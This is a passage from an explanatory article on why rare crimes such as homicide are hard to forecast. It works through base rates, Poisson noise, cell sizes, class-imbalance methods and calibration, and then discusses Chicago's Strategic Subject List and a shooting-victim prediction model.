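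If police flag those 100 cells every day for a year, they make 36,500 predictions, and 10 killings occur in them. About one flag in 3,650 is correct, a precision of 0.03%, although the PAI is a respectable 10. No algorithm could do better with these rates, because the example already assumes perfect knowledge of them.

Police could do better only if they knew on which days a cell's risk was higher, and the rise would have to be very large to matter. In Philadelphia, another shooting nearby was 33% more likely for two weeks after a shooting. If killings followed the same pattern, the daily risk in one of the riskiest cells would rise from one in 3,650 to about one in 2,740. Even a tenfold rise would only bring it to one in 365.

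### Finding the dangerous cells

In practice, police would have to work out which cells are dangerous from where people have already died. Suppose they have ten years of records, and the other 9,900 cells share the remaining 90% of the risk equally. A dangerous cell then expects one killing in the decade and an ordinary cell expects 0.09. The Poisson formula gives the following picture:

| Killings in the cell in ten years | Dangerous cells | Ordinary cells | Share that are dangerous |
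|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 9,040 | 0.4% |
| One | 37 | 822 | 4% |
| Two | 18 | 37 | 33% |
| Three or more | 8 | 1 | 87% |

More than a third of the 100 most dangerous cells have no killings in ten years. If police flag every cell with at least one killing, 93% of the 923 flagged cells are ordinary ones where a killing happened by chance. If they flag only cells with three or more killings, nearly all the flagged cells are dangerous, but they find only 8 of the 100.

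### How many crimes are enough?

In a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation is the square root of the average, so a count of n events has an uncertainty of about √n. Dividing this by n gives the relative standard error, about 1/√n. It is 50% for 4 events, 20% for 25 and 10% for 100, so halving this error takes four times as many events.

An error of 20% is a loose standard, since the true rate probably lies between 60% and 140% of the estimate. Even so, meeting it takes 25 events, and the time needed to collect them depends on the crime. The table uses the example city, which has 100 killings a year and 20 robberies a day.

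| Crime and cell | Events a year | Years to collect 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Killing, average cell | 0.01 | 2,500 |
| Killing, one of the riskiest 100 cells | 0.1 | 250 |
| Robbery, average cell | 0.73 | 34 |
| Robbery, cell with ten times the average | 7.3 | 3.4 |

Analysts can estimate how unevenly risk is spread across a city long before they can tell which cells are risky. Mohler, Brantingham and colleagues assumed in *Reducing bias in estimates for the law of crime concentration* that each cell has its own constant Poisson rate and that these rates follow a gamma distribution across cells. In simulations, a few hundred events were enough to estimate the shape of that distribution, and therefore how concentrated crime is.

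The researchers needed this method because raw counts of a rare crime exaggerate how concentrated it is. If a city has one killing in a day, one cell has 100% of that day's killings. Chicago had 8,911 homicides from 2001 to 2017, or about 524 a year, and the researchers divided the city into 6,524 cells. In an average year, at least 92% of the cells must be free of homicide, even if the killings fall at random, so a one-year map will always seem to show hot spots, whether or not any exist. The raw yearly counts put about 35% of killings in the hottest cells, while the corrected estimate put 15% there.

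### Why old data stop helping

A city's pattern of crime can change within a few years, long before a cell collects 25 killings.

London's knife killings doubled from 50 in the financial year 2016/17 to 100 in 2017/18, according to *Forecasting Knife Homicide Risk from Prior Knife Assaults in 4835 Local Areas* (Massey, 2019). Chance alone would rarely move a total of 50 by more than about 20 from one year to the next, so the underlying risk must have risen. The boroughs with the most homicides also changed. In the first half of the decade to 2018, they were three adjoining boroughs in south-central London, and in the second half they were in the far north, east and west.

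Massey also reports that only one of the areas with a knife killing in the first five years had another in the next five. This figure is hard to accept as it stands, because about 17 areas would have had at least one killing in each five-year period even if the killings had been scattered at random.

The rates of common crimes also change over time. *Crime Hot Spot Forecasting* (Gorr and Olligschlaeger, 2002) uses nine years of police data from Pittsburgh, where crime rose from 1990 to 1992, fell sharply until about 1995, then levelled off and began to rise slowly again. Anyone forecasting in 1996 from the previous five years had data from two opposite trends, neither of which continued. Using data from further back reduces the error from chance by adding more crimes, but those crimes happened when conditions in the city were different.

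### Larger cells, longer windows, broader categories

Since nobody can wait 250 years, forecasters collect more events for each prediction by making it less specific.

They can enlarge the cells. If the example city merges its 10,000 cells into 100 blocks, an average block has one killing a year and takes 25 years to record 25. If the 100 dangerous cells are all next to each other and form one block, that block has 10 killings a year and soon stands out. But if each dangerous cell is in a different block, it contributes 0.1 killings a year and the 99 ordinary cells around it together contribute 0.9. Every block then has the same risk, so the map can't show where the dangerous cells are.

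In Pittsburgh, Gorr and Olligschlaeger started with cells 1,500 feet on a side, but these had too few crimes to fit their models reliably. They settled on cells of 4,000 feet, or about ten city blocks, which was larger than they had hoped and much larger than a hot spot. They also compared the error of month-ahead forecasts with the number of crimes in each of the city's six police precincts. With 30 or more crimes a month, the average error was about 20%, and below 30 it rose steeply. Chance alone produces an average error of about 15% at 30 crimes a month, so a better algorithm could have removed only a small part of the error. The example city has about eight killings a month, well short of 30 even if the whole city is treated as one cell.

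Newer models face the same compromise as those in the Pittsburgh study, which is more than 20 years old. *Comparing Machine Learning-Based Crime Predictions Across Micro-Geographic Units* (2025) tested monthly forecasts of home burglary on street segments and on grids with cells of many sizes, always flagging 5% of the street network. Street segments generally caught more burglaries but produced many false alarms. Squares 400 metres on a side gave the best balance of recall and precision. *Scaling Risk* (2026) tested risk terrain modelling in 32 Swedish urban areas and also found that cell size strongly affected performance.

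A longer window has a different drawback, which is that it gives less information about when a crime will happen. Over a whole year, each of the 100 riskiest cells in the example has a 9.5% chance of at least one killing, so a yearly flag is right about one time in ten, compared with one in 3,650 for a daily flag. The forecast is no better, because it covers the same cells and the same 10 killings. Officers who wanted to be present when a killing happened would have to stay all year.

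Even a month can be too short a period for predicting a less common crime. Hardyns and Khalfa (2023), in *Predicting crime across cities and regions*, trained the same kind of neural network for two Belgian cities and one larger urban region, which they did not name. They predicted crime for three separate months of 2016, in cells of 200 by 200 metres. The table shows recall for "aggressive theft", which covers purse snatching and robbery with a weapon or threats.

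| Setting | Thefts in 2016 | January | May | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 1,241 | 25% | 23% | 14% |
| City B | 466 | 78% | 54% | 20% |
| Urban region C | 3,543 | 69% | 61% | 66% |

The results were steadiest in the region with the most thefts and least steady in the city with the fewest. Testing the system in city B only in January would have given a very misleading idea of it. The number of thefts doesn't explain all the differences, though. City B averaged about 39 thefts a month, and chance alone would not usually move recall from 78% to 20% with that many, so the thefts had probably shifted to other places as well. City A also had far more thefts than city B but a lower recall in every month. Hardyns and Khalfa suggest that departments with too few crimes use larger areas or longer periods, or group related crimes together.

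Grouping crimes is the easiest way to get a larger count, but it can hide a model's failure to predict the rare ones. In their 2025 study of four American cities, Albors Zumel and colleagues combined homicide with assault and robbery as "violent crime". Homicide made up 1.3% of all the incidents they used in Chicago and 0.4% in Los Angeles, or about 2.3% and 0.6% of the violent ones. A model could miss every homicide in Chicago and lose only about two percentage points of recall for violent crime.

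Their data were sparse, which explains the grouping. Between 98% and 99.4% of the cells in the four cities had no crime of any of the five types in an average half-day. Chicago had about 3,470 homicides in five years, or roughly one for every 3,100 combinations of cell and half-day.

Other recent work, including the Newark benchmark, also uses broad categories. In *Predicting neighborhood-level violence from features of the physical and social environment*, Pear, Smirniotis and Kagawa (2025) modelled all violent crime, and violent crime with a firearm, in the census tracts of Cleveland and Detroit. In Pittsburgh, the violent category included rape, homicide, robbery and aggravated assault. A good score in such a category is very weak evidence of how well the model predicts rape or homicide, because the more common crimes determine nearly all of the score.

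Grouping crimes helps if they have the same causes in the same places. This is plausible for shootings and gang killings, but less so when a man kills his wife at home, which may have nothing to do with how many robberies happen on the street outside.

### Small towns and the countryside

Burglary is also rare in a small enough place. Mohler and colleagues point out that 88% of the 9,579 American cities that reported serious crimes to the FBI for 2016 had fewer than 1,000 violent and property crimes combined. Suppose a town of 500 cells has 100 burglaries a year. An average cell has one every five years, so it would take 125 years to have 25. A cell with five times the average risk would still take 25 years, and its houses may have new locks and owners by then.

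Kadar, Maculan and Feuerriegel (2019), in *Public decision support for low population density areas*, tried to forecast burglaries in the Swiss canton of Aargau, a mostly low-density area nearly twice the size of New York City. They made daily forecasts for cells of 200 by 200 metres, and only 0.06% of their observations, about one in 1,700, included a burglary. A burglary in an average cell in Aargau was only about twice as likely as a killing in the most dangerous cells of the example city.

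Their best model, which used resampling to correct for the imbalance, caught 24.6% of burglaries by flagging the top 5% of cells, compared with 18.1% for an unadjusted model. That is about five times what chance would catch, but it implies that only about one flag in 340 was right. The researchers note that more than half of household burglaries in the United States happen in sparsely populated areas, so forecasting tools designed for big cities leave out a large share of victims.

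### Predicting killings from assaults

Because killings are rare, forecasters can instead count a more common crime that tends to happen in the same places. London had 66 non-fatal stabbings for each fatal one in 2016/17. If stabbings and killings are distributed across the city in the same way, a cell that would have 25 killings in 250 years would have 25 stabbings in about four years.

Massey tested this on 4,835 small census areas of about 1,700 residents each. Police records had no code to distinguish stabbings from threats with a knife, so someone had to read thousands of crime reports to find the stabbings. Massey compared the 3,506 non-fatal stabbings found for 2016/17 with the 97 knife killings in the following year, counting only attacks with a known location. No area had more than one killing.

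| Stabbings in the first year | Areas | Share of all areas | Killings in the next year | Share of killings | Areas with a killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 41 | 0.8% | 6 | 6% | 15% |
| 5 or more | 76 | 1.6% | 9 | 9% | 12% |
| 2 or more | 790 | 16% | 39 | 40% | 5% |
| 1 or more | 2,048 | 42% | 67 | 69% | 3% |
| Any number | 4,835 | 100% | 97 | 100% | 2% |

The risk of a killing within a year was 15% in the 41 worst areas and 1.1% in areas with no stabbings, so a killing was about 14 times as likely in the worst areas. This is a strong result for a homicide forecast. A police commander would want to know about a risk that high in a place small enough to walk across.

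However, the 15% is based on only six killings in 41 areas, so the true risk could be anywhere from about 7% to 28%. Massey argues that the results need no test of statistical significance because they cover every known case and not a sample. That is reasonable for describing 2017/18, but not for forecasting the next year, when chance could change both the number of killings and where they happen. The paper also mentions a risk of 33% in places with ten stabbings, but that figure comes from one killing in three areas, and the two areas with even more stabbings had no killings.

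In *Plotting Predictive Crime Curves*, Wheeler did a similar test with public data. He ranked 4,831 London areas by their assaults from 2008 to 2017 and checked how well the ranking predicted where the 147 homicides from January 2018 to February 2019 occurred. The AUC was 0.66, a little better than chance. Ranking the areas by their past homicides was hardly better than chance, even with ten years of data. This fits the table of dangerous and ordinary cells, since most areas had no past homicides to rank them by.

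The highest-ranked areas matter most for hot-spot policing, because police can give intensive attention to only a few places. On Wheeler's curve, the PAI is 3 to 5 for the top 30 areas and about 3 for the top 150. The top 30 areas had about three to five of the 147 homicides, and the top 150 had about 14. Wheeler doubts that homicide is concentrated enough to justify hot-spot policing, and he wouldn't call a strategy hot-spot policing if it had to cover 1,000 areas.

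Massey's 41 worst areas had six killings, a PAI of about 7. At a PAI of 4 they would have had about three, and the difference could easily be luck. Counting stabbings may still be better than counting all assaults, especially for predicting knife killings.

### The case for ranking places anyway

Police and city councils can still act without predicting individual killings, because they only need to know which places will stay dangerous, and they can learn that over several years. Better street lighting, for example, works every night, so nobody needs to predict when it will prevent a death. If a lasting measure cut killings by a fifth in the riskiest 100 cells of the example city, it would save about two lives a year.

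There is good evidence that serious violence recurs in the same places. *Spatial de-concentration of fatal and nonfatal firearm violence in Boston, MA, 2007–2021* assigned 3,341 shootings to 31,152 street segments and intersections. It found that 56% were at a place that had more than one shooting during the period, compared with about 10% if they had been scattered at random. Shootings became less concentrated over those years, so a ranking of places would still need regular updates.

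In London, 41 areas had six or more stabbings in a year. If the 3,506 stabbings had been scattered at random, the expected number of such areas would have been less than one. Knife killings cluster less strongly. Over ten years, 57 areas had at least two killings, compared with about 33 expected by chance.

Chicago has enough homicides for a long record to be useful. The curve that Mohler and colleagues fitted to its cells implies that cells with five homicides in 17 years would average about four in the next 17, while cells with none would average about 0.3. This assumes that each cell's risk stays constant. Risks will change somewhat, but the gap is so large that the ranking would hold even if they changed considerably.

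Ranking also makes more sense when the aim is to prevent violence in general. The 41 worst areas in London had 310 non-fatal stabbings in the first year. Reducing stabbings there would be worthwhile even if it prevented no killings.

It works less well if the aim is to prevent most killings. The 41 areas had 6 of the 97 deaths, so preventing every killing there would still have left 91. Reaching 40% of the deaths would have meant working in 790 areas, 751 of which had no knife killing that year. Massey proposes giving every area some attention and the riskiest areas the most. But 58 of the 97 killings happened in areas with one stabbing or none the year before, so a force that divided its effort in proportion to the killings would spend 60% of it in those 4,045 areas, the safest in the city.

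## What can methods for imbalanced data fix?

In policing, as in fraud detection and medicine, cases without the event being predicted vastly outnumber cases with it. Machine learning researchers call this class imbalance and have developed many methods to address it. Some help an algorithm make better use of the records it has, and others add records from elsewhere, but none can remove the element of chance in where a rare crime happens.

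### Why a classifier keeps predicting "no crime"

A classifier is an algorithm that sorts cases into categories, here "crime" and "no crime". Most classifiers estimate a probability for each case and by default predict a crime only if that probability is above 50%. The example city has 20 robberies a day in 10,000 cells, so even a cell with ten times the average risk has only a 2% chance of a robbery on a given day. The classifier therefore predicts "no crime" for every cell, even if all its probabilities are right. This would be the correct answer if a false alarm were as bad as a miss, because it leads to the fewest mistakes.

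Training can make the problem worse. An algorithm learns by adjusting its estimates to reduce its total error on past cases. Because 99.8% of those cases are empty cells, it can reach a low total error while learning almost nothing about robberies. *Uncertainty-Aware Crime Prediction With Spatial Temporal Multivariate Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from daily forecasts for New York. One version of the neural network, which modeled crime counts as a bell curve, predicted almost no crime anywhere. It was right about every case without a crime, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was below 0.1.

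### Moving the cutoff

The easiest remedy is to lower the cutoff. If missing a robbery is M times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to flag a cell when its probability of a robbery is above 1/(M + 1). For M = 99, the cutoff is 1% instead of 50%. Police rarely put a number on M. More often, they choose the cells with the highest probabilities, up to the number they have time to visit, which sets a cutoff implicitly.

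Lowering the cutoff stops a classifier from always predicting "no" and needs no retraining. But it can't improve a poor ranking of the cells, because it leaves their order unchanged.

### Resampling and weighting

Developers can also change the training data. Undersampling keeps every case with a crime and a random selection of the others, usually an equal number. Oversampling keeps everything and duplicates the crime cases until there are as many of them as of the others. A variant called SMOTE creates new crime cases instead of copying old ones. It takes a real crime case, picks another that closely resembles it, and creates a case at a random point between the two. If one burglary happened in a cell with 40 residents per hectare and a similar one in a cell with 60, the invented burglary might be in a cell with 47. Class weights make an error on a crime case count for more in the total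 error, without changing the data.

Kadar and colleagues compared all of these on burglaries in Aargau, a mostly low-density Swiss canton. They left out forests and other land without buildings, then followed the remaining 10,149 cells for 1,096 days from January 2014. Of the 11.1 million combinations of cell and day, 6,266 had a burglary. Of the 64 predictors, four counted recent burglaries in and around the cell, 52 described the place and its residents, and eight covered the weather, holidays and the like. They trained a random forest on the first two years and tested it on the third.

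| Method | Burglaries caught in top 5% of cells | Burglaries caught in top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 18.1% | 53.1% |
| Class weights | 21.0% | 58.7% |
| Oversampling by duplication | 15.5% | 40.8% |
| SMOTE | 16.2% | 41.3% |
| Undersampling, random | 23.3% | 59.1% |
| Undersampling, keeping the cases most like burglaries | 12.5% | 43.2% |
| Ten random undersamples, averaged | 24.6% | 60.4% |

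The last row shows the researchers' proposed method, which they call a hyper-ensemble. A single undersample uses only about 4,000 of the 7.4 million cases without a burglary in the training years. The hyper-ensemble draws ten different undersamples, trains a forest on each and averages the ten scores for each cell.

It raised the hit rate without flagging more cells, so the gain came from ranking the cells better, not just from accepting more false alarms to reduce misses. In absolute terms the gain is modest. The canton had between five and six burglaries a day, and the top 5% of cells numbered 507. If police could have watched all 507, they would have been in the right cell for about one more burglary every three days.

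Most of this gain came from undersampling itself; averaging added only 1.3 percentage points at the 5% level. The gain also depended on the algorithm. With a single undersample, a logistic regression, which is a much simpler model, predicted 24.6% of burglaries at that level, the same as ten forests. The forests did better when police could cover 20% of the cells. In a logistic regression, undersampling mainly moves all the scores up or down together, so it should hardly affect the ranking. This suggests that undersampling mostly corrected a weakness of random forests, and that a logistic regression on the full data might have done about as well.

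Both kinds of oversampling made the forecasts worse than no adjustment. Balancing the data by duplication means repeating each burglary nearly 1,800 times, and a forest can then do well in training by memorising the exact cells and conditions of past burglaries. SMOTE creates synthetic cases instead of exact copies, but nobody knows whether a burglary would happen in those cases. *Stop Oversampling for Class Imbalance Learning* (2022), a critical review, argues that this is why synthetic cases can produce good results on paper and bad ones in practice.

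### What a score of 0.9 means after resampling

A model trained on balanced data gives scores that are far too high to read as probabilities. If a developer keeps all the crimes and only a fraction b of the other cases, the odds of a crime in the training data are 1/b times the real odds. Multiplying the odds by b undoes this, so a score s corresponds to a true probability of

p = bs / (bs − s + 1)

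*Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) credits this correction to Dal Pozzolo and colleagues (2015). Suppose the base rate is 0.1%, or one crime for every 999 other cases. Balancing the data means keeping one in 999 of the other cases, so b = 1/999. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the balanced data but 9 to 999 in the real world, a probability of about 0.9%. A score of 0.5 means a probability of 0.1%, the base rate. The score has to reach 0.999 before a crime is as likely as not.

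The correction never changes the order of the cells, so a department that only wants a ranked list can skip it. It matters if an officer reads the score as the chance of a crime, or if an analyst adds up scores to estimate how many crimes to expect. It also matters when comparing types of crime. If separate models for burglary and homicide are both trained on balanced data, a cell can score 0.9 on both, though a burglary there may be hundreds of times as likely as a homicide.

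The formula assumes that the model fits the undersampled data perfectly. When it doesn't, developers can recalibrate the model by comparing its scores with how often crimes occurred in separate data with the real base rate. A common way to do this, Platt's scaling, fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. Phelps and colleagues prove that this curve has the wrong shape for a model that fits the undersampled data perfectly, and they recommend a more flexible one.

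Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies on five public data sets, none of them about crime. The gap was 0.052 without resampling, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. In the most unbalanced data set, with 70 ordinary cases for each rare one, undersampling raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.395, largely because only about 50 training cases were left. The formula did not repair the scores after SMOTE, probably because invented cases change what the rare class looks like as well as its size. Recalibrating on separate data did repair them, reducing the gap from 0.090 to 0.026.

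The Swiss burglary data are about 25 times as unbalanced as Liu's most extreme case, so these results may understate the problem for crime. Leaving the data unbalanced can also produce inaccurate probabilities. In simulations in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024), decision trees trained on unbalanced data overestimated the probability of the rare event by up to 23.4%.

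### How tests on imbalanced data go wrong

Resampling can also make a model's test results unreliable. If developers oversample before splitting the data into training and test sets, copies of the same crime can end up in both. The model's score then counts correct predictions on cases it has already seen. SMOTE causes the same problem, because an invented training case may closely resemble the real test case it was made from. *Investigating bankruptcy prediction models in the presence of extreme class imbalance* (2019) points out that oversampling before the split also puts many invented cases in the test set, which then no longer resembles the real world.

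The best-documented example comes from medicine. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies that tried to predict premature birth from 300 recordings of electrical activity in the uterus, 38 of them from pregnancies that ended early. Many reported near-perfect predictions. The researchers suspected that 11 of the 24 machine learning studies they found had oversampled before splitting the data into training and test sets, and they rebuilt all 11 to test this. They concluded that the near-perfect scores came from the resulting leak between the two sets. One study of the same recordings that avoided this mistake had an AUC of only 0.60.

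Splitting crime data at random across time can also leak information. Suppose a burglar targets the same street on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. A random split may put Monday and Friday in the training set and Wednesday in the test set, so the model predicts Wednesday's burglary using Friday's. Police forecasting on Tuesday would not know about Friday's burglary. Kadar and colleagues avoided this by testing only on the final year.

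In *Crime Prediction Model using Three Classification Techniques*, Alsubayhin, Ramzan and Alzahrani (2024) randomly split 878,049 San Francisco crime records from 2003 to 2015, training on 80% and testing on the rest. They also used SMOTE, but didn't say whether they applied it before or after splitting the data. Their models predicted what type of crime a record described, not whether a crime would happen, and the best was right only 43% of the time. The study is evidence that researchers still use random splits on crime data, but it doesn't measure how much this raises scores.

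Even with no leak, a balanced test set makes precision look much better than it would be in use. The robbery model from the one-day example has a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%. On a test set with 1,000 robbery cells and 1,000 empty ones, it would flag 500 cells correctly and 50 wrongly, for a precision of 91%, compared with 2% in the real city.

### Models built for many zeros

Instead of changing the data, a developer can choose a model that expects most counts to be zero. The usual choice for crime is the zero-inflated negative binomial. It gives the probability of y crimes in a cell in one time window as

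P(0) = π + (1 − π)(1 − p)ʳ

P(y) = (1 − π) × C(y + r − 1, y) × pʸ(1 − p)ʳ, for y = 1, 2, 3, …

- π is the probability that the cell is in a state where no crime can happen, such as a shopping street when the shops are shut.
- r and p describe the count in the other state, where crime can happen but often doesn't. The average count there is rp/(1 − p).
- C(y + r − 1, y) is a binomial coefficient, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

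The negative binomial part resembles the Poisson distribution but allows more variation. Its variance is 1/(1 − p) times its mean, whereas a Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean. This suits crime, which tends to come in bursts.

For example, with π = 0.6, r = 1 and p = 0.2, the chance of no crime is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 92%. Of that, 60 percentage points come from the state where crime can't happen and 32 from the state where it can but doesn't. The chance of exactly one crime is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 6.4%, which leaves 1.6% for two or more.

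A zero in the records looks the same whether a cell is immune to killings or is at risk but happened to have none. An average cell in the example city has 0.01 killings a year, so a plain Poisson distribution already gives it a 99% chance of having none in a given year. A large share of zeros therefore doesn't prove that some cells are immune, and the model needs other evidence to distinguish immune cells from those at risk.

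Wang and colleagues compared this zero-inflated model with a plain negative binomial on four types of crime in New York, in cells 3 km wide. The zero-inflated model had a lower average error, 0.213 crimes against 0.230, but a slightly lower F1 score, 0.656 against 0.664. It correctly predicted 96.6% of the cases with no crime, compared with 93.0% for the plain model. In both New York and Chicago, adding π made the model better at predicting zeros but no better overall at finding crimes.

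Average error is a weak test when most counts are zero. The New York data have about 0.26 crimes per cell, day and type of crime, so a program that always predicted zero would have an average error of about 0.26. The study's simplest baseline, which repeats past counts, has a higher error of 0.30. The zero-inflated model has a lower error than both, but it improves less on the always-zero program than on the baseline.

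Kurihana, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Rich Multi-Modal Data for Spatial-Temporal Homophily-Embedded Graph Learning Across Domains*, tried a similar model on sparser data from three cities. They predicted crimes per census tract in four-hour periods in Chicago and six-hour periods in Oakland, and arrests per day in Pittsburgh. The table compares the average error of their full zero-inflated model with that of a historical average.

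| City | Share of zeros | All tracts: historical average | All tracts: zero-inflated | Five most populated tracts: historical average | Five most populated tracts: zero-inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 88% | 0.216 | 0.159 | 0.946 | 0.991 |
| Oakland | 93% | 0.053 | 0.044 | 0.786 | 0.775 |
| Pittsburgh | 97% | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.803 | 0.863 |

The model did better across each city as a whole, but in Chicago and Pittsburgh it did worse in the five most populated tracts, which have far more crime than most. Its F1 score was also slightly lower than that of the historical average in all three cities. This is not much of an improvement for a police department, which needs to know where crime will be high.

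### Borrowing from other places and crimes

A cell with no homicides in 17 years still has some risk of one. Pooling estimates that risk from both the cell's own record and the records of other cells, as in the curve that Mohler's group fitted to homicides in Chicago. The other cells provide information about what is normal in the city, but pooling will underestimate the risk in a cell that is dangerous for reasons the others don't share.

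Kadar and colleagues tried the reverse, dividing their cells into three groups by population density and training a separate model for each. At the 5% level, the separate models predicted only 10.5% to 15.6% of burglaries, against 24.6% for the model of the whole canton. This comparison makes pooling look better than it is, because a model of the whole canton can predict many burglaries just by ranking towns above villages. The 10.5% is for the least populated third, which had 151 burglaries in the test year, so most days had none. The study seems to have counted those days as failures, since the model's AUC there was 0.25, far worse than random guessing.

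Pooling days into weeks also appeared to help a great deal, as the top 5% of cells then contained 51.9% of burglaries. But police could use one weekly list on all seven days and catch the same share, so a good daily model should have come close to this figure. The weekly data also imply about 8,700 combinations of cell and week with a burglary, while the daily data have only 6,266 combinations of cell and day with one. This is impossible if both cover the same burglaries. Perhaps the weekly data include burglaries whose exact day was unknown.

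Pooling can extend across types of crime and cities. In *Learning A Universal Crime Predictor with Knowledge-guided Hypernetworks*, Karimova, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one model on New York and Chicago, whose police use different crime categories. They built a network of related legal terms from Wikipedia so that the model could use what it learned about "larceny" in New York to forecast "theft" in Chicago. They report lower errors than a dozen other models. Removing either the network of terms or the component that adapts the model to each crime raised the errors, most of all for robbery and assault.

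These errors are hard to interpret, though. For burglary in New York the average error was 0.44, while a program that always predicted zero would average about 0.17 across all cells and days. The researchers may have averaged only over cases where a crime occurred, which would leave out false alarms. The study also doesn't show that pooling helps with homicide, because its rarest crime had more than 31,000 cases in two years and the researchers left forecasting with very little data to future work.

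Transfer learning is a more direct way to help a city with few records. Developers train a model on data from a city with many records, then continue training it on the target city's few records. Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024), in *Network-Based Transfer Learning Helps Improve Short-Term Crime Prediction Accuracy*, tried this with Austin, Baltimore, Chicago and Minneapolis, using crime records and mobile phone data from 2020 to predict which census tracts would have a crime the next day.

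The largest gain was for violent crime in Austin, where starting from the Chicago model with one month of local data raised the F1 score by 9.7% (for example, from 0.30 to 0.33). Most gains were much smaller. With seven months of local data, transfer from a single city made property crime forecasts worse in 8 of 12 pairings. Combining the predictions of models from three cities by vote was safer and usually helped a little. Chicago gained least, perhaps because the other cities are too small for models trained on them to help much there.

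Data from another city can make a forecast worse, which researchers call negative transfer. Newer methods try to prevent this by giving more weight to the districts most like those in the target city. *SCOT* (2026) notes that many methods also assume comparable areas, such as grid cells, while real districts differ in number and shape from city to city and have no natural counterparts elsewhere.

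Proxy events add information from the same city. In London, for example, stabbings gave a useful ranking for knife killings. Shots fired could do the same for gun killings, because shots that miss are much more common than fatal ones and may be nearly as informative about a street.

### Better use of old data, or new data

Moving the cutoff only exchanges misses for false alarms. Zero-inflated models have so far had a similar effect, predicting zeros better but high-crime places worse. Resampling, class weights and ensembles add no information either, but they can help an algorithm find more of what is already in the data, as undersampling did in Switzerland. Pooling, transfer and proxies add information, but it is useful only if the other places or crimes follow similar patterns.

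A rough comparison from the Swiss study suggests that adding predictors helped slightly more than correcting the imbalance. The correction raised the hit rate at the 5% level from 18.1% to 24.6%. With the corrected method, the hit rate was 16.1% using recent burglaries alone and 24.6% with the other predictors added. Nearly all of that gain came from descriptions of the places and their residents, which gave a hit rate of 23.3% without any crime data as predictors. However, the study's counts of past burglaries went back only 14 days. A count over several years might have supplied much of the same information from the police's own files.

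## Can police records identify who will kill or be shot?

Forecasts about people face the same difficulty as forecasts about places, because killing is so rare. Suppose that 100 people in a city of a million will kill someone within a year, and that a tool flags 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 future killers and 9,999 other people, so only about 0.9% of the 10,089 people on its list would kill someone.

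People on this list are 89 times as likely to kill as the average resident, so the tool ranks people very well. But police who acted on it would wrongly suspect 111 people for each future killer they identified. For half the people on the list to be future killers, the tool could wrongly flag only 90 people, or about one in 11,000.

As with places, developers can raise the base rate and therefore the precision by choosing an easier question. They can score only people the police already know, predict over several years instead of one, or count all serious violence, not just killings.

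### Chicago's list of 426 people

The first version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List came from research showing that gun violence is concentrated in social networks. Its only two inputs were the number of people arrested with the subject who were later killed, and the number of later homicide victims who had been arrested with one of the subject's co-arrestees but not with the subject. Both counts covered five years and gave recent links more weight. For people with many links, the formula produced risks thousands of times the general public's. The designers didn't trust these figures and capped the score at "500+".

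In March 2013 the Chicago police put 426 people on the list and sent the names to district commanders. The city had 405 homicides in the following year. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated this pilot for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

| Group | People | Killed within a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.7% |
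| Linked to a homicide victim but not on the list | 17,754 | 64 | 0.4% |
| Other people with an arrest record | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% |
| No criminal record | About 2 million | 85 | 0.004% |

The people on the list were about 47 times as likely to die by homicide as the average resident, but only three of the 426 were killed, and 402 of the 405 victims were not on it. A longer list would not have helped much, because the formula could not pick out the 338 victims who had no recorded link to an earlier victim. People on the list were killed at only twice the rate of people who had such links but weren't on it, and with three deaths that difference could easily be luck.

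Saunders and colleagues compared the 426 people on the list with others who had similar records and scores, and found no significant difference in how many were shot or killed. The city had about four fewer homicides a month after the list was introduced. But when the researchers moved the start date in their analysis back to October 2012, they found a fall of about the same size, so the decline had begun before the list existed.

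One reason may be that nobody had decided what to do with the names. Commanders got no specific instructions, and in 33 of 48 presentations at police management meetings, nobody mentioned the list. Most districts simply told officers to contact the people on it. Officers were about 50% more likely to record a street contact with those people than with their matches.

People on the list were also 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. This figure is based on only nine arrests, but the police offered an explanation. They said officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting, even though its formula was designed to find likely murder victims.

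The pilot tested only the first version of the list. The developers reported that 29% of the top 400 people on the fourth version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is a big improvement, but the figure includes offenders as well as victims. If officers used the list to find suspects, some of the arrests counted as correct predictions may have happened because of the list.

Later versions used more of a person's own history, including age at the latest arrest, weapons arrests and how many times the person had been a victim of a shooting, battery or assault. The police also used gang membership and drug arrests for a time but then dropped them, according to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*. The programme received $3.8 million in federal grants, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police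 Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). By the time the police shut it down in 2019, its databases covered more than 300,000 people, according to the ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group that had opposed the programme.

### Predicting victims instead of shooters

A later study of the same city got much better results by predicting only who would be shot. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) used Chicago police records from 1999 to 2019. It covered the 643,975 people who, on at least one prediction date, had at least one arrest, or two reports of being a crime victim, in the previous 50 months. The model had 1,411 predictors, covering people's own arrests and victimisations, those of people connected to them through earlier incidents, and demographic details.

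The researchers trained the model on earlier periods, then ranked 327,181 people by their risk of being shot, fatally or not, in the 18 months from April 2018. Of the 500 people with the highest scores, 83 were shot, or 16.6%. That is 19 times the rate for everyone the model scored and 106 times the rate for the average Chicagoan. (The first version of the paper gave 13% and 130 times, and the 2024 revision replaced both figures.)

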